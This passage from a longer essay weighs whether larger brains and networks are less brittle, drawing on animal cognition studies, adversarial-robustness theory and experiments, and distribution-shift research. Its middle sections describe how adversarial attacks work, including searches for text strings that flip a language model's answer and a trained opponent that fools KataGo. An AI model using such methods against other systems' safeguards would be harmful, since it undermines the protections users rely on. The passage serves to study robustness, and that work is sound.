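Humans rank first only in the last column, where the elephant falls just below the chimpanzee, which seems reasonable. But Herculano-Houzel had previously proposed that the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum together was the best predictor, and the elephant has three times as many of those as we do. She narrowed the predictor to the cortex after seeing a result that didn't fit the old one, so the elephant supports the new version less than it would have if she had predicted the result. Whales could change the ranking again. In her 2013 chapter, she had no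 direct counts for them and estimated that a 3.65-kilogram whale brain would have 21 billion neurons if whales follow the rodent rule and 212 billion if they follow the primate one.

### Testing 36 species

*The comparative science of “self-control”* describes a study, published in 2014, in which MacLean and colleagues compared 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the A-not-B task, the animal learns that food is always in one place, then watches the food being moved to another. Searching the old place is an error. In the cylinder task, the animal learns to take food out of an opaque tube by reaching round to the open end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and an animal that reaches straight for the food bumps into the wall of the tube.

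The cylinder task is a nearly pure test of brittleness, because the tube looks different but the method the animal has already learned still works. The main complication is that seeing the food also tempts the animal.

Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of the scores. However, Dunbar and Shultz (2025) point out in *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* that the relationship held only among monkeys and apes. If brain volume and scores were unrelated, a correlation as strong as the one in monkeys and apes would arise less than 1 per cent of the time, while one as strong as that in the other mammals would arise 71 per cent of the time. Monkeys and apes were also the only group to score above chance on the A-not-B task. On the cylinder task, which tests something closer to brittleness, rodents and carnivores did about as well as monkeys and apes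 despite having smaller brains.

These comparisons include very few non-primate species. The degrees of freedom that Dunbar and Shultz report for the A-not-B task imply that it covered three bird species and one rodent species, too few to rule out a relationship with brain size.

It also isn't clear that such tasks measure a single ability. Dunbar and Shultz analysed five tasks that researchers had used to test self-control in seven primate species. Scores on the A-not-B task clustered with willingness to wait for a larger reward. The other three tasks, such as choosing the swing door that won't knock the food off a shelf, formed a separate cluster, which they think reflects an understanding of cause and effect. An animal could therefore be flexible in one of these ways and not the other. Even among primates, brain size doesn't always predict performance. *An evidence-based critical review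 of the mind-brain identity theory* cites mouse lemurs, which do as well as monkeys on a primate intelligence test with brains 1/200th the size.

The elephants did badly. In *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, published in Nautilus, Herculano-Houzel suggests that they may not have enough neurons in the front of the cortex for such decisions.

### Crows and parrots

Birds used to be the best argument against the idea that larger brains make animals more flexible. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these three members of the crow family match apes at holding back an unproductive movement, which the cylinder task tests. Chappell (2016) notes in *Bird brains* that absolute brain size predicted scores among the birds, but that they matched primates with much larger brains.

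Differences in neuron count explain much of how birds with small brains can be so flexible. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A macaw's brain is the size of a walnut and a macaque's is the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016).

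The bird counterpart to the cortex is the pallium, whose neurons are arranged in clusters rather than the six layers found in most of our cortex. Birds and mammals have evolved separately for over 300 million years. If birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons have similar abilities, the arrangement of neurons may matter less than their number. The research group AI Impacts tested this by matching a macaw with a squirrel monkey (3.1 and 3.2 billion neurons) and a grey parrot with an owl monkey (1.6 and 1.5 billion). It gave 83 people descriptions of how the animals behave in the wild, with clues to their identity removed where possible. The raters judged the macaw and squirrel monkey more intelligent overall than the other pair, mainly because both use tools, and saw no overall difference between birds and primates.

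This is weak evidence because it consists of people's impressions of four animals, and most of those people were online survey workers. The pairs also match only in total neurons. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum, compared with 0.26 in mammals. At that ratio, the macaw would have about 1.9 billion pallial neurons. The squirrel monkey has about 1.3 billion neurons in its cortex, which is an unusually high share of its total for a mammal. If the number of neurons in these regions were decisive, the macaw should have come out ahead, although a survey like this could easily miss the difference.

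Pigeons have 17 times fewer pallial neurons than ravens, according to *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (2017). *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* quotes a suggestion that a surplus of neurons may bring "faster and more flexible learning", which would make some abstract abilities much easier to acquire. On this view, a small brain might reach the same ability as a large one but need more practice.

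Some birds still don't fit the pattern that animals with larger brains tend to be more flexible. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports that a small songbird does well on the cylinder task. Parrots are good at waiting for a larger reward, and *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* raises the possibility that the task measures their motor self-regulation poorly.

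### Bees

A honeybee has about a million neurons, and the human cortex has about 16,000 times as many. Yet according to Scientific American, honeybees find their way through mazes and landscapes about as well as mammals do. In the 2004 picture-matching experiment, bees that had practised only on identical pictures could often pick out a different picture of the same kind. Moravec's description of bee behaviour as stereotyped is therefore too simple.

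Bees are evidence against any strong version of premise 2, on which a system must be very complex before it can cope with novelty at all. They are weaker evidence against the claim that complexity helps. The bees in that experiment still made many mistakes, and a bee that generalises well about flowers may not generalise well about anything else. Insects can also be very rigid, like Moravec's ants, which circled on their own scent trail.

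### Differences between people

*Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* notes that people with larger brains score higher on intelligence tests on average. The correlation is modest. A correlation of 0.25, for example, would mean that differences in brain volume account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Volume is also an indirect measure of neuron count, and the essay identifies no study of whether people with higher scores have more neurons.

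*The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the number of cortical neurons varies by 100 per cent or more between people, with one study finding between 10 and 25 billion. A person with 10 billion has barely more than a gorilla's 9 billion, but presumably talks, reads and plans like other people. Counting errors may have exaggerated the range, since three studies put the human average at 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Even so, the number of cortical neurons probably can't explain the whole difference between people and gorillas.

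Connections between brain areas seem to matter too. Scientific American describes a 2009 study of 29 healthy people in which those whose brain areas communicated most directly and quickly had the best working memory, the ability to hold several items in mind at once.

### Can one number stand for a whole animal?

Barton and Barrett, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), think the search for the right count is misguided. They compare it to arguing about whether an engine's size or its number of cylinders better measures how it works. Either might correlate with acceleration, but neither would explain how engines differ, especially if the comparison included aircraft. They also regard intelligence across species as an abstraction based on what humans happen to do well, unlike acceleration, which is a real quantity.

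One of their examples is the A-not-B task, which psychologists also give to babies. A baby who fails can pass, with no increase in brain size, if an experimenter attaches weights to its arms during part of the test or stands it up instead of sitting it down. If posture can alter a baby's score, differences between the bodies of a lemur, an elephant and a crow could easily alter the animals' scores.

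This criticism also affects what the evidence shows about functional complexity. An animal may have great functional complexity but look limited because experimenters tested only a few of its functions. For example, an elephant needs many input-dependent operations to control its trunk, but none of them improves its score on the cylinder task.

One reply is that a rough measure can still be useful. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) quotes Jensen and colleagues as calling neuron counts in the upper forebrain the "best available brain-based proxy" for cognitive performance in birds and mammals. The paper disputes their case, but says both sides consider the correlation too noisy to predict how a particular species behaves. Premise 2 requires only that complexity tends to help, so noise alone doesn't refute it.

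Another reply is to compare animals with more similar bodies. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which birds with more pallial neurons were more innovative. Absolute and relative brain size also correlated with innovation, so the survey doesn't show that the number of neurons, rather than brain size, was the cause. Differences in bodies would be most misleading if they correlated with brain size. Monkeys and apes, for example, have grasping hands and excellent vision as well as large brains, and all three could help them in experiments designed by humans, who are also primates.

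### What carries over to artificial networks

Developers often enlarge a network by keeping its basic design and adding units, so the comparison among primates is probably the most relevant. Primates with larger brains tend to behave more flexibly. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* suggests a mechanism that could apply to both brains and networks. A system with more concepts than neurons has to use each neuron for several unrelated concepts, which then interfere. Extra neurons reduce the overlap, so learning to solve one problem is less likely to spoil the solution to another. This is speculative, but if it is right, greater size would directly reduce brittleness.

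Elephants may show a limit to this benefit. If most of an elephant's extra neurons serve its trunk and hearing, those neurons may do little to help it solve other problems. Extra parameters in a model might similarly improve only the abilities that training rewards.

Some of the drawbacks of a large brain don't carry over to artificial networks. Long nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so a primate cortex with ten times as many neurons has only about seven times as many that send fibres to distant areas. Larger brains also have more specialised areas. Mark Changizi, a theoretical neurobiologist quoted in Scientific American, thinks this specialisation is largely a way of coping with the wiring problem and doesn't show that the brain is smarter. Artificial networks have communication problems of their own, but a connection between two units doesn't have to grow longer as the network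 gets bigger.

The more serious difficulty is that evolution changed wiring and learning along with size. Natural selection for flexible behaviour would favour any change that helped, whether it added neurons, connected them differently or lengthened childhood. Dunbar and Shultz attribute the self-control of monkeys and apes partly to the frontal pole, a region at the front of the brain that other animals appear to lack. They cite a study in which macaques with damage to this and neighbouring regions took longer to adjust when the rewarded choice changed. A larger brain without these regions might not be as flexible. Engineers can isolate the effect of size by training a small and a large network of the same design on the same data, but biologists can't breed a monkey with twice as many neurons and everything else unchanged.

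## Brittleness under deliberate attack

One of the harshest tests of a network uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. The panda image that a network classified as a gibbon was one. Researchers first found adversarial examples in image classifiers, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) lists later findings in image captioning, speech recognition and reinforcement learning. If increasing size makes networks less brittle, larger ones should be harder to fool in this way.

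### How a tiny change can have a large effect

Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who brightens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens every other pixel by 0.01 raises the sum by 0.0001 per pixel, or 1 in total. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the sum by only about 0.01. The deliberate change is therefore about 100 times as effective, although a person would hardly notice either.

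A real network has many layers of such units, but anyone who knows its parameters can still calculate which way to nudge each pixel. A network can cope well with random speckle and still fail under attack, because speckle produces typical inputs near the original picture, while an attacker searches for the worst one.

To compare networks, researchers limit how much the attack may change each pixel. The usual limit is about 3 per cent of the brightness range (8/255) for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and half that for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories. A network's score is the share of attacked pictures it still classifies correctly. The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to give the right answers to the altered inputs.

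### A proof that smoothness needs size

The strongest theoretical case for size is in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, where Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that a network can't fit noisy data smoothly unless it has far more parameters than there are data points.

Smoothness here means having a small Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that produced it:

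$$\text{Lip}(f) = \max_{x \neq x'} \frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and its output for some cat picture is exactly 1. If its Lipschitz constant is 2, an attacker must move the picture a distance of at least 0.5 to bring the output down to 0, where the answer flips. If the constant is 50, a distance of 0.02 might be enough. A small constant therefore rules out adversarial examples close to the picture.

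Suppose a network with *p* parameters is trained on *n* examples, each consisting of *d* numbers. The labels contain some random errors, and the network fits the data so closely that it learns some of those errors along with the real pattern. The proof is easiest to follow in the extreme case where every label is 1 or −1, chosen by coin flip, and the network reproduces all of them.

It begins with an assumption about the data called isoperimetry. Under this assumption, a function with a small Lipschitz constant *L* stays close to its average on almost all inputs. The probability that it differs from its average by *t* or more is at most

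$$2\exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

where *c* depends on the data. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere behave like this. Much of the surface of an ordinary globe is far from the equator, but on a sphere of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions, nearly all of it is within 0.1 of the equator. Height above the equator has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and it is close to zero almost everywhere.

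The average of a single function chosen without looking at the data can't be near both 1 and −1, so for at least one label, the function has to be 1 or more away from its average to fit each example with that label. Leaving out constants, isoperimetry makes the chance of being that far away about exp(−*d*/*L*²) for one example. The examples are independent and a fair share have each label, so the chance of fitting all of them is about exp(−*nd*/*L*²).

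A network isn't limited to one function, since training can choose any setting of the parameters. If each parameter had 1,000 possible values, there would be 1,000^*p* functions to choose from. Call this number *M*. The chance that at least one of them fits the data is no more than *M* times the chance for one:

$$\Pr(\text{some function fits}) \leq M\,e^{-nd/L^2}$$

This is tiny unless log *M* is at least about *nd*/*L*². With 1,000 values per parameter, log *M* is about 7*p*, and a finer grid of values would change only the 7. So, up to such factors, *p* must be at least *nd*/*L*², which is the same as

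$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The full theorem also covers approximate fits and labels that are only partly random. It applies to almost any kind of network, as long as the parameters aren't enormous.

The classical rule of thumb is that fitting *n* data points takes about *n* parameters. A network of that size can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant will be at least about √*d*, or 28 for 784-pixel images. Halving the constant takes four times as many parameters, and reducing it to about 1 takes *nd* parameters, 784 times the classical number. Gwern's theory that brains are far larger than their tasks require draws on this law.

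### Do real networks fit the law?

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with earlier experiments on networks of different sizes, adversarially trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits of 784 pixels each. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 per cent, no better than guessing, to about 90 per cent at roughly 2 × 10^5 parameters, and reached about 95 per cent at 3 × 10^6.

Multiplying 60,000 by 784 gives a prediction of 4.7 × 10^7 parameters, which is too high. In images of handwritten digits, many pixels are nearly always blank and neighbouring ones tend to match, so the images vary in fewer than 784 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke therefore used an effective dimension of between 15 and 150, which gives 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. This overlaps with the observed range only between 10^6 and 3 × 10^6. The classical rule gives 6 × 10^4, which is below the observed range.

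ImageNet has 1.4 × 10^7 images of about 2 × 10^5 numbers each. "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" guesses that the effective dimension of these images is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixels. The law then requires 10^10 to 10^11 parameters for a robust model, but the networks being adversarially trained on ImageNet had only 10^8 to 10^9. The paper suggests that nobody had a robust ImageNet model may be because the networks were too small.

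Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, and the ImageNet figure depends almost entirely on the data's effective dimension. One study they cite estimates it at about 40. At that value the law requires 5.6 × 10^8 parameters, but existing networks already had that many and weren't robust. Bubeck and Sellke point out that data packed into a small region can behave as if it had more dimensions, so 40 may be too low. The comparison is also inexact because the law concerns how well a network fits its training data and how steep it is at its steepest point, whereas the MNIST experiments measured accuracy on new pictures under attack.

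### Why size might still not be enough

The law gives a necessary condition for smoothness, and a network can meet it without being useful. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function with about *nd* parameters and a small Lipschitz constant that fits every training label by storing all the training examples and putting a smooth bump around each one. This is a lookup table, like the table of a million products that performed a single function. It is large and smooth, but it has very little functional complexity and gives no useful answer for an input far from its stored examples. The law therefore supports a direct link between size and one kind of robustness, but not premise 2, that low functional complexity causes brittleness.

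*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis of random-feature models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. These models stayed sensitive to small changes in their input at every size, while another type of model became robust once it had about *nd* parameters.

The required size might also be smaller than *nd*. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped the isoperimetry assumption and allowed any data within a bounded region. They could then prove only that *L* is at least about √(*n*/*p*), so a network with about as many parameters as data points might be smooth. This doesn't prove that *n* parameters are enough, because a weaker assumption naturally gives a weaker conclusion. But they think this bound matches practice better, since networks with 10^7 to 10^8 parameters can robustly fit ImageNet's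 10^7 training images.

Wu and colleagues also found that no model size is enough when a huge number of data points lie in a low-dimensional space. Some points will be very close together but have different noisy labels, so *L* must be at least about *n*^(1/*d*), whatever the number of parameters. This limit hardly matters for ImageNet, because its 14 million images give a value of only about 1.5 even with an effective dimension of 40.

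All of these results apply only to networks that have learned some of the noise in their data. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early can avoid this. Large language models probably avoid it during pretraining too, because fitting the noise takes roughly as many parameters as data points. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, for example, learned from 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If each token counts as a data point, the version with 14 billion parameters had over 1,000 data points per parameter, so the law can't explain why a model like that is brittle.

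Peter extends the law to weaker assumptions. For example, the data can come from several sources that differ in how strongly they satisfy isoperimetry, and successive inputs can depend on one another, like frames of a video. This makes the law more relevant to real data, but it still gives only a necessary condition.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law to performance on new data, which Bubeck and Sellke had left as an open problem. Suppose label noise makes an average squared error of 0.25 unavoidable on new data, and a network has memorised enough noise to cut its training error to 0.09. If the network is so smooth that an attack can move its output by at most 0.1, its training error under attack is at most (√0.09 + 0.1)², or 0.16, but its error on new data is still at least 0.25. A smooth network can therefore look more robust on its training examples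 than it is on new data.

One result in the other direction guarantees larger models some robustness. *Bigger Is Safer* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) studies a simplified, one-layer version of the transformer (the design behind most language models) that learns a task from examples in its input. The paper proves that the change in tasks this model can safely tolerate grows at least as fast as the square root of the width of its attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the input. Heads four times as wide would therefore be enough to double the tolerance. In simulations, tolerance grew as head width to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. Tests on 21 real language models, with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters, agreed with the theory only in a general way.

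### Packing many features into few units

None of these proofs identifies what an attack exploits inside a network. One proposal is that networks pack too many features into too few units. A feature is a property the network represents, such as "has fur" or "is in French", and it corresponds to a direction in the space of the units' activity. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another. It can represent many more features if their directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. The overlap usually does little harm because only a few features are active at once.

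An attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur naturally. If one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising each of those by 0.05 raises the first by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, ten times the increase in any of the others.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are easier to attack when they represent more features than they have units, which is called superposition. They used toy networks that had 20 units for 100 features, and increased superposition by making each feature rarer in the data. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped at one particular arrangement of features. Conversely, adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only this second effect, and only indirectly. Adversarially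 trained versions were easier to break down into separate features, which suggests that they had less superposition.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest experiment. It used toy networks that sorted inputs into classes through a narrow layer. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed at every strength, because changing the network's answer required changing the input so much that the correct answer changed too. When the researchers added classes but kept the number of units fixed, accuracy under attack fell.

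They also tested classifiers that sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten categories. With only two units in the narrow layer, the overlaps between categories predicted the pattern of successful attacks with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units the correlation dropped to 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded. Packing is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but it can't be the only cause.

This account supports the case for size but weakens the argument from complexity. If the number of features stays the same, extra units reduce the overlap between them, much as extra neurons might keep concepts apart in a larger brain. But adding functions without adding units would make a network more brittle, because it would be doing too much for its size. Larger networks also learn more features. According to Stevinson and colleagues, ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 categories using 512 dimensions,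 or about two per dimension, while the much larger language model Llama 3 8B distinguishes over 128,000 tokens using 4,096 dimensions, or about 31 per dimension. By this crude count, the larger model is packed much more tightly.

Packing could also explain why robustness reduces accuracy, since a network that spreads its features out has room for fewer of them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that adversarially trained networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered ImageNet pictures than ordinary networks of the same design.

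### Larger image classifiers

Larger image classifiers are usually harder to attack. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted a line to models of very different sizes and found that the attack success rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. However, that rate averages results over several kinds of altered image, including random perturbations and other changes not designed to make a particular model fail, so the drop may overstate how much size helps against deliberate attacks.

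*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers under a strong attack. The last column shows the classifiers' relative robustness.

| Classifier | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% | 59% |
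| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% | 67% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% | 78% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% | 76% |

The larger classifiers keep more of their accuracy under attack, so they are less brittle as well as more accurate. But the classifiers also differ in design, and ResNet-101 had a shorter training run.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied size more carefully. They adversarially trained eight networks of one basic design on CIFAR-10, with between 6 and 316 million parameters and between 5 and 100 million artificially generated pictures. With data of perfect quality, the loss followed the formula

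$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training pictures and the other letters are constants. Larger networks did better, but no increase in *N* can reduce the second or third term. When the pictures were of high quality, the best use of extra training compute was to increase size and data at about the same rate. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters. A network with 79 million, trained on more pictures with the same compute, beat it by about one percentage point.

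Bartoldson and colleagues' best network classified 73.7 per cent of the attacked pictures correctly. The highest score in Bunzel's survey two years later was 75.3 per cent, by a network that scored 93.6 per cent on unaltered pictures and so kept about four-fifths of its accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that scores will level off near 90 per cent even with unlimited compute. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. Training their best network took over 10^21 operations, so even on this easy set of pictures, matching humans by scaling up the present method would take up to a billion times as much computation, though a better method could need less.

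### Human and monkey vision

The predicted ceiling of 90 per cent is partly a fault of the test, because some attacks change what a picture shows. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming they would have recognised all the others, their average score on the whole set would be 90.5 per cent. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the original object had become unrecognisable or looked like something else. Excluding these raises the network's score to 79.5 per cent and the estimated human score to 96.5 per cent. The gap stays at about 17 percentage points, so the invalid pictures help explain the ceiling but do not explain the difference between people and the network.

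This comparison favours people, because the attacks targeted the network. An attacker can calculate the most damaging change from a network's parameters, but nobody can do that for a human brain. The nearest substitute is to attack a network and try the result on people. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a study in which small changes to detailed photographs misled people, especially when researchers designed the changes using adversarially trained networks. Changes designed using ordinary networks fooled people only when they had limited time to look. Another study they cite found that primate neurons are also susceptible to adversarial attack. Biological vision therefore seems more robust than a network's, though it can still be fooled.

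Even if changes that fool robust networks also affect people and monkeys, adversarial training may not make networks see as we do. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two categories. Each classifier agreed with people's choices 49 to 51 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, while the majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice 85 to 87 per cent of the time.

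The average had to be about 50 per cent because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers, so exactly one agreed with each person's choice. That makes the figure weaker evidence against the classifiers than it looks. The more informative result is that none of the four did better than the rest. A fairer test compared people's choices with those of 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with people 67 per cent of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time. A network can therefore learn to resist tiny changes and still draw the boundaries between categories differently from people.

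### Larger language models

Howe and colleagues ran the most direct test of size. They used Pythia, a family of language models with a consistent design and the same training text, so the models differ almost only in size. The versions they tested had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. They trained each one briefly on 20,000 examples of a simple task, such as deciding whether a film review was positive. A program then searched for a short string of text that would change the model's answer when added to the input. They counted only inputs that the model had got right before the attack, so a model couldn't appear more robust just by being more accurate.

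The effect of size depended on the task.

- On film reviews (the IMDB task), attacks succeeded almost 100 per cent of the time against the smallest model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest.
- On WordLength, which asks whether the first of two words is longer than the second, larger models were no more robust than small ones. They were better at the task itself, with ordinary accuracy of about 96 per cent for the largest and 88 per cent for the smallest.
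- On Spam, which asks whether an email is junk, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Size also had mixed effects in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam.

The results on WordLength and Spam are strong evidence against the idea that size reliably removes brittleness, because the Pythia models differed in almost nothing but size. They don't show why size helped so much with film reviews. The tasks were also simple, and the models were much smaller than the largest in use today.

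Larger models did have a clear advantage in adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds cut the success rate of attacks from over 90 per cent to under 20 per cent, and more rounds brought it below 5 per cent at every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to become equally robust, but each round took so much more compute that they used more overall. This advantage may explain why larger chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had already been through safety training, were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. On this evidence, larger models are better at learning to be robust, but they still need to be trained for it.

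The training only partly protected the models against new attacks. The researchers had trained them against text added at the end of the input. When the attacking text came slightly earlier, the larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the very beginning, no model was reliably protected. At every size tested, attackers could also cancel the benefit of a doubling in the defenders' compute by less than doubling their own. This advantage shrank as models grew, so if the trend continues, defenders might gain the advantage once models are large enough.

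### Go programs

Game-playing programs show that a system can far surpass people and still be brittle. In 2023 Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect in time. People learned this method and beat KataGo with it too.

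Attempts to fix the fault have had limited success. In 2024 a group that included some of the same researchers tried training KataGo on positions of this kind, training it against new attackers over many rounds, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some of these defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all of them, most by using another version of the same trick. KataGo's network is much smaller than a large language model, so a larger one might do better. But KataGo had already become superhuman at Go after millions of games against itself, and it still missed a threat that amateurs can see.

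## Brittleness under ordinary changes of input

Most changes in an AI system's inputs are accidents rather than attacks. People misspell words, take blurred photographs, and put questions at the end of long, mostly irrelevant emails. Researchers call the general problem distribution shift, meaning that the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on.

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, define it with probabilities. If *X* is the input and *Y* is the right answer, a shift occurs when

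$$P_{\text{train}}(X, Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X, Y)$$

They focus mostly on covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, *P(X)*, changes but the relation between inputs and right answers, *P(Y|X)*, stays the same. For example, when a classifier trained on daytime photographs is used on night-time ones, the pictures look different, but the correct label for a picture of a cat is still "cat".

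Models often fail under such a shift because of shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that happens to predict the answer in training. In Waterbirds, a standard test of this, most water birds in the training pictures appear against water and most land birds against land. A network can do well on these pictures by relying on the background, but it will then misclassify a duck in a forest. Since the shortcut works during training, it isn't obvious why a larger network would avoid it.

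### Three measures of robustness

Researchers who say that a larger model is "more robust" may mean that it has higher accuracy on changed inputs, that its accuracy falls by fewer percentage points when the inputs change, or that it keeps a larger share of its original accuracy (its relative robustness). The same results can show that a larger model is more robust by one of these measures and less robust by another.

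Before a language model reads text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into pieces called tokens in one standard way. But the model's vocabulary also contains shorter pieces, so the word "time" could be fed to it as "ti" and "me", or letter by letter, without changing the text. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, split texts at random in this way and tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. One task, MLQA, was to find the answer to a question in a passage. They report the drop in score as a percentage of the original score, so the second and third columns of figures below are approximate conversions.

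| Model size | Score, standard tokens | Score, unusual tokens | Points lost | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 47.6 | 40.6 | 7.0 | 85.4% |
| 8 billion | 58.1 | 51.1 | 7.0 | 88.0% |
| 14 billion | 65.3 | 58.2 | 7.1 | 89.2% |

The largest model scores nearly 18 points more than the smallest on unusual tokens. It loses just as many points as the smallest when the tokens are unusual, though this is a modestly smaller share of its score, at 10.84 per cent compared with 14.65. If it had lost the same share as the smallest model, it would still have scored about 55.8. So only about 2.5 of the 18 points come from being less brittle, and the rest come from being better at the task.

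On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, the models' original scores were all between 44 and 46. From the smallest model to the largest, the relative loss fell from 21 to 16 per cent, and the points lost fell from about 9.3 to 7.3. The largest model was therefore less brittle by both measures, though hardly any better at the task.

Counting the points a model loses favours bad models, because a model that scores 10 can't lose more than 10. Relative robustness becomes meaningless when a model scores close to chance. For example, the smallest Qwen3 scored 26 per cent on a test with four options per question, where chance is 25 per cent, and did 27 per cent better with unusual tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi dismiss this result as arbitrary because the model often failed to follow the instructions.

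### Image classifiers

Early evidence from photographs suggested that larger models were less brittle, provided they had enough training data. Djolonga and colleagues compared two classifiers of the same general design, one with about 17 times as many parameters as the other. They tested both on several sets of photographs, including some with added blur or noise and some of objects in odd poses in cluttered rooms. The larger classifier made 5 to 20 per cent fewer errors. Giving it 13 times as many training pictures and ten times as many training steps cut its errors by 20 to 30 per cent. When there were too few pictures for the length of training, a larger classifier could make more errors than a smaller one.

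In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) also found that whether larger models are more robust depends on the amount of pretraining data. They tested vision transformers, which apply the design behind language models to images, with 86 to 632 million parameters. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones when pretrained on 1.3 million images. With 300 million, errors fell steadily as model size increased, on ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs and paintings.

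These results are mostly about accuracy on changed pictures, and some of the improvement comes from better classification overall. Djolonga and colleagues found that scores on the changed sets closely tracked ordinary accuracy across 39 models. But they also found that increasing model size and training data together helped much more on changed pictures than on the standard test set, so better classification overall probably doesn't explain all of the improvement.

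Shortcuts have proved harder to remove. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that enlarging standard classifiers didn't help on Waterbirds, or on Camelyon17, which tests whether a network trained on tissue slides from some hospitals works on slides from another. On a set of satellite photographs, only the first increase in size helped. Switching to generative classifiers did help. A standard classifier learns which label goes with a picture, while a generative classifier learns what pictures with each label look like and chooses the label that makes the new picture most likely. It can't rely on the background alone, because it also has to model the bird. The two types still generalised differently in a test on online comments where they had equal numbers of parameters.

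The change in training reduced brittleness without any increase in size. This is evidence against premise 2 only if functional complexity didn't increase either. But a network that models the whole picture may well carry out more distinct operations than one that checks for water, in which case the result fits premise 2 and counts against premise 3 instead.

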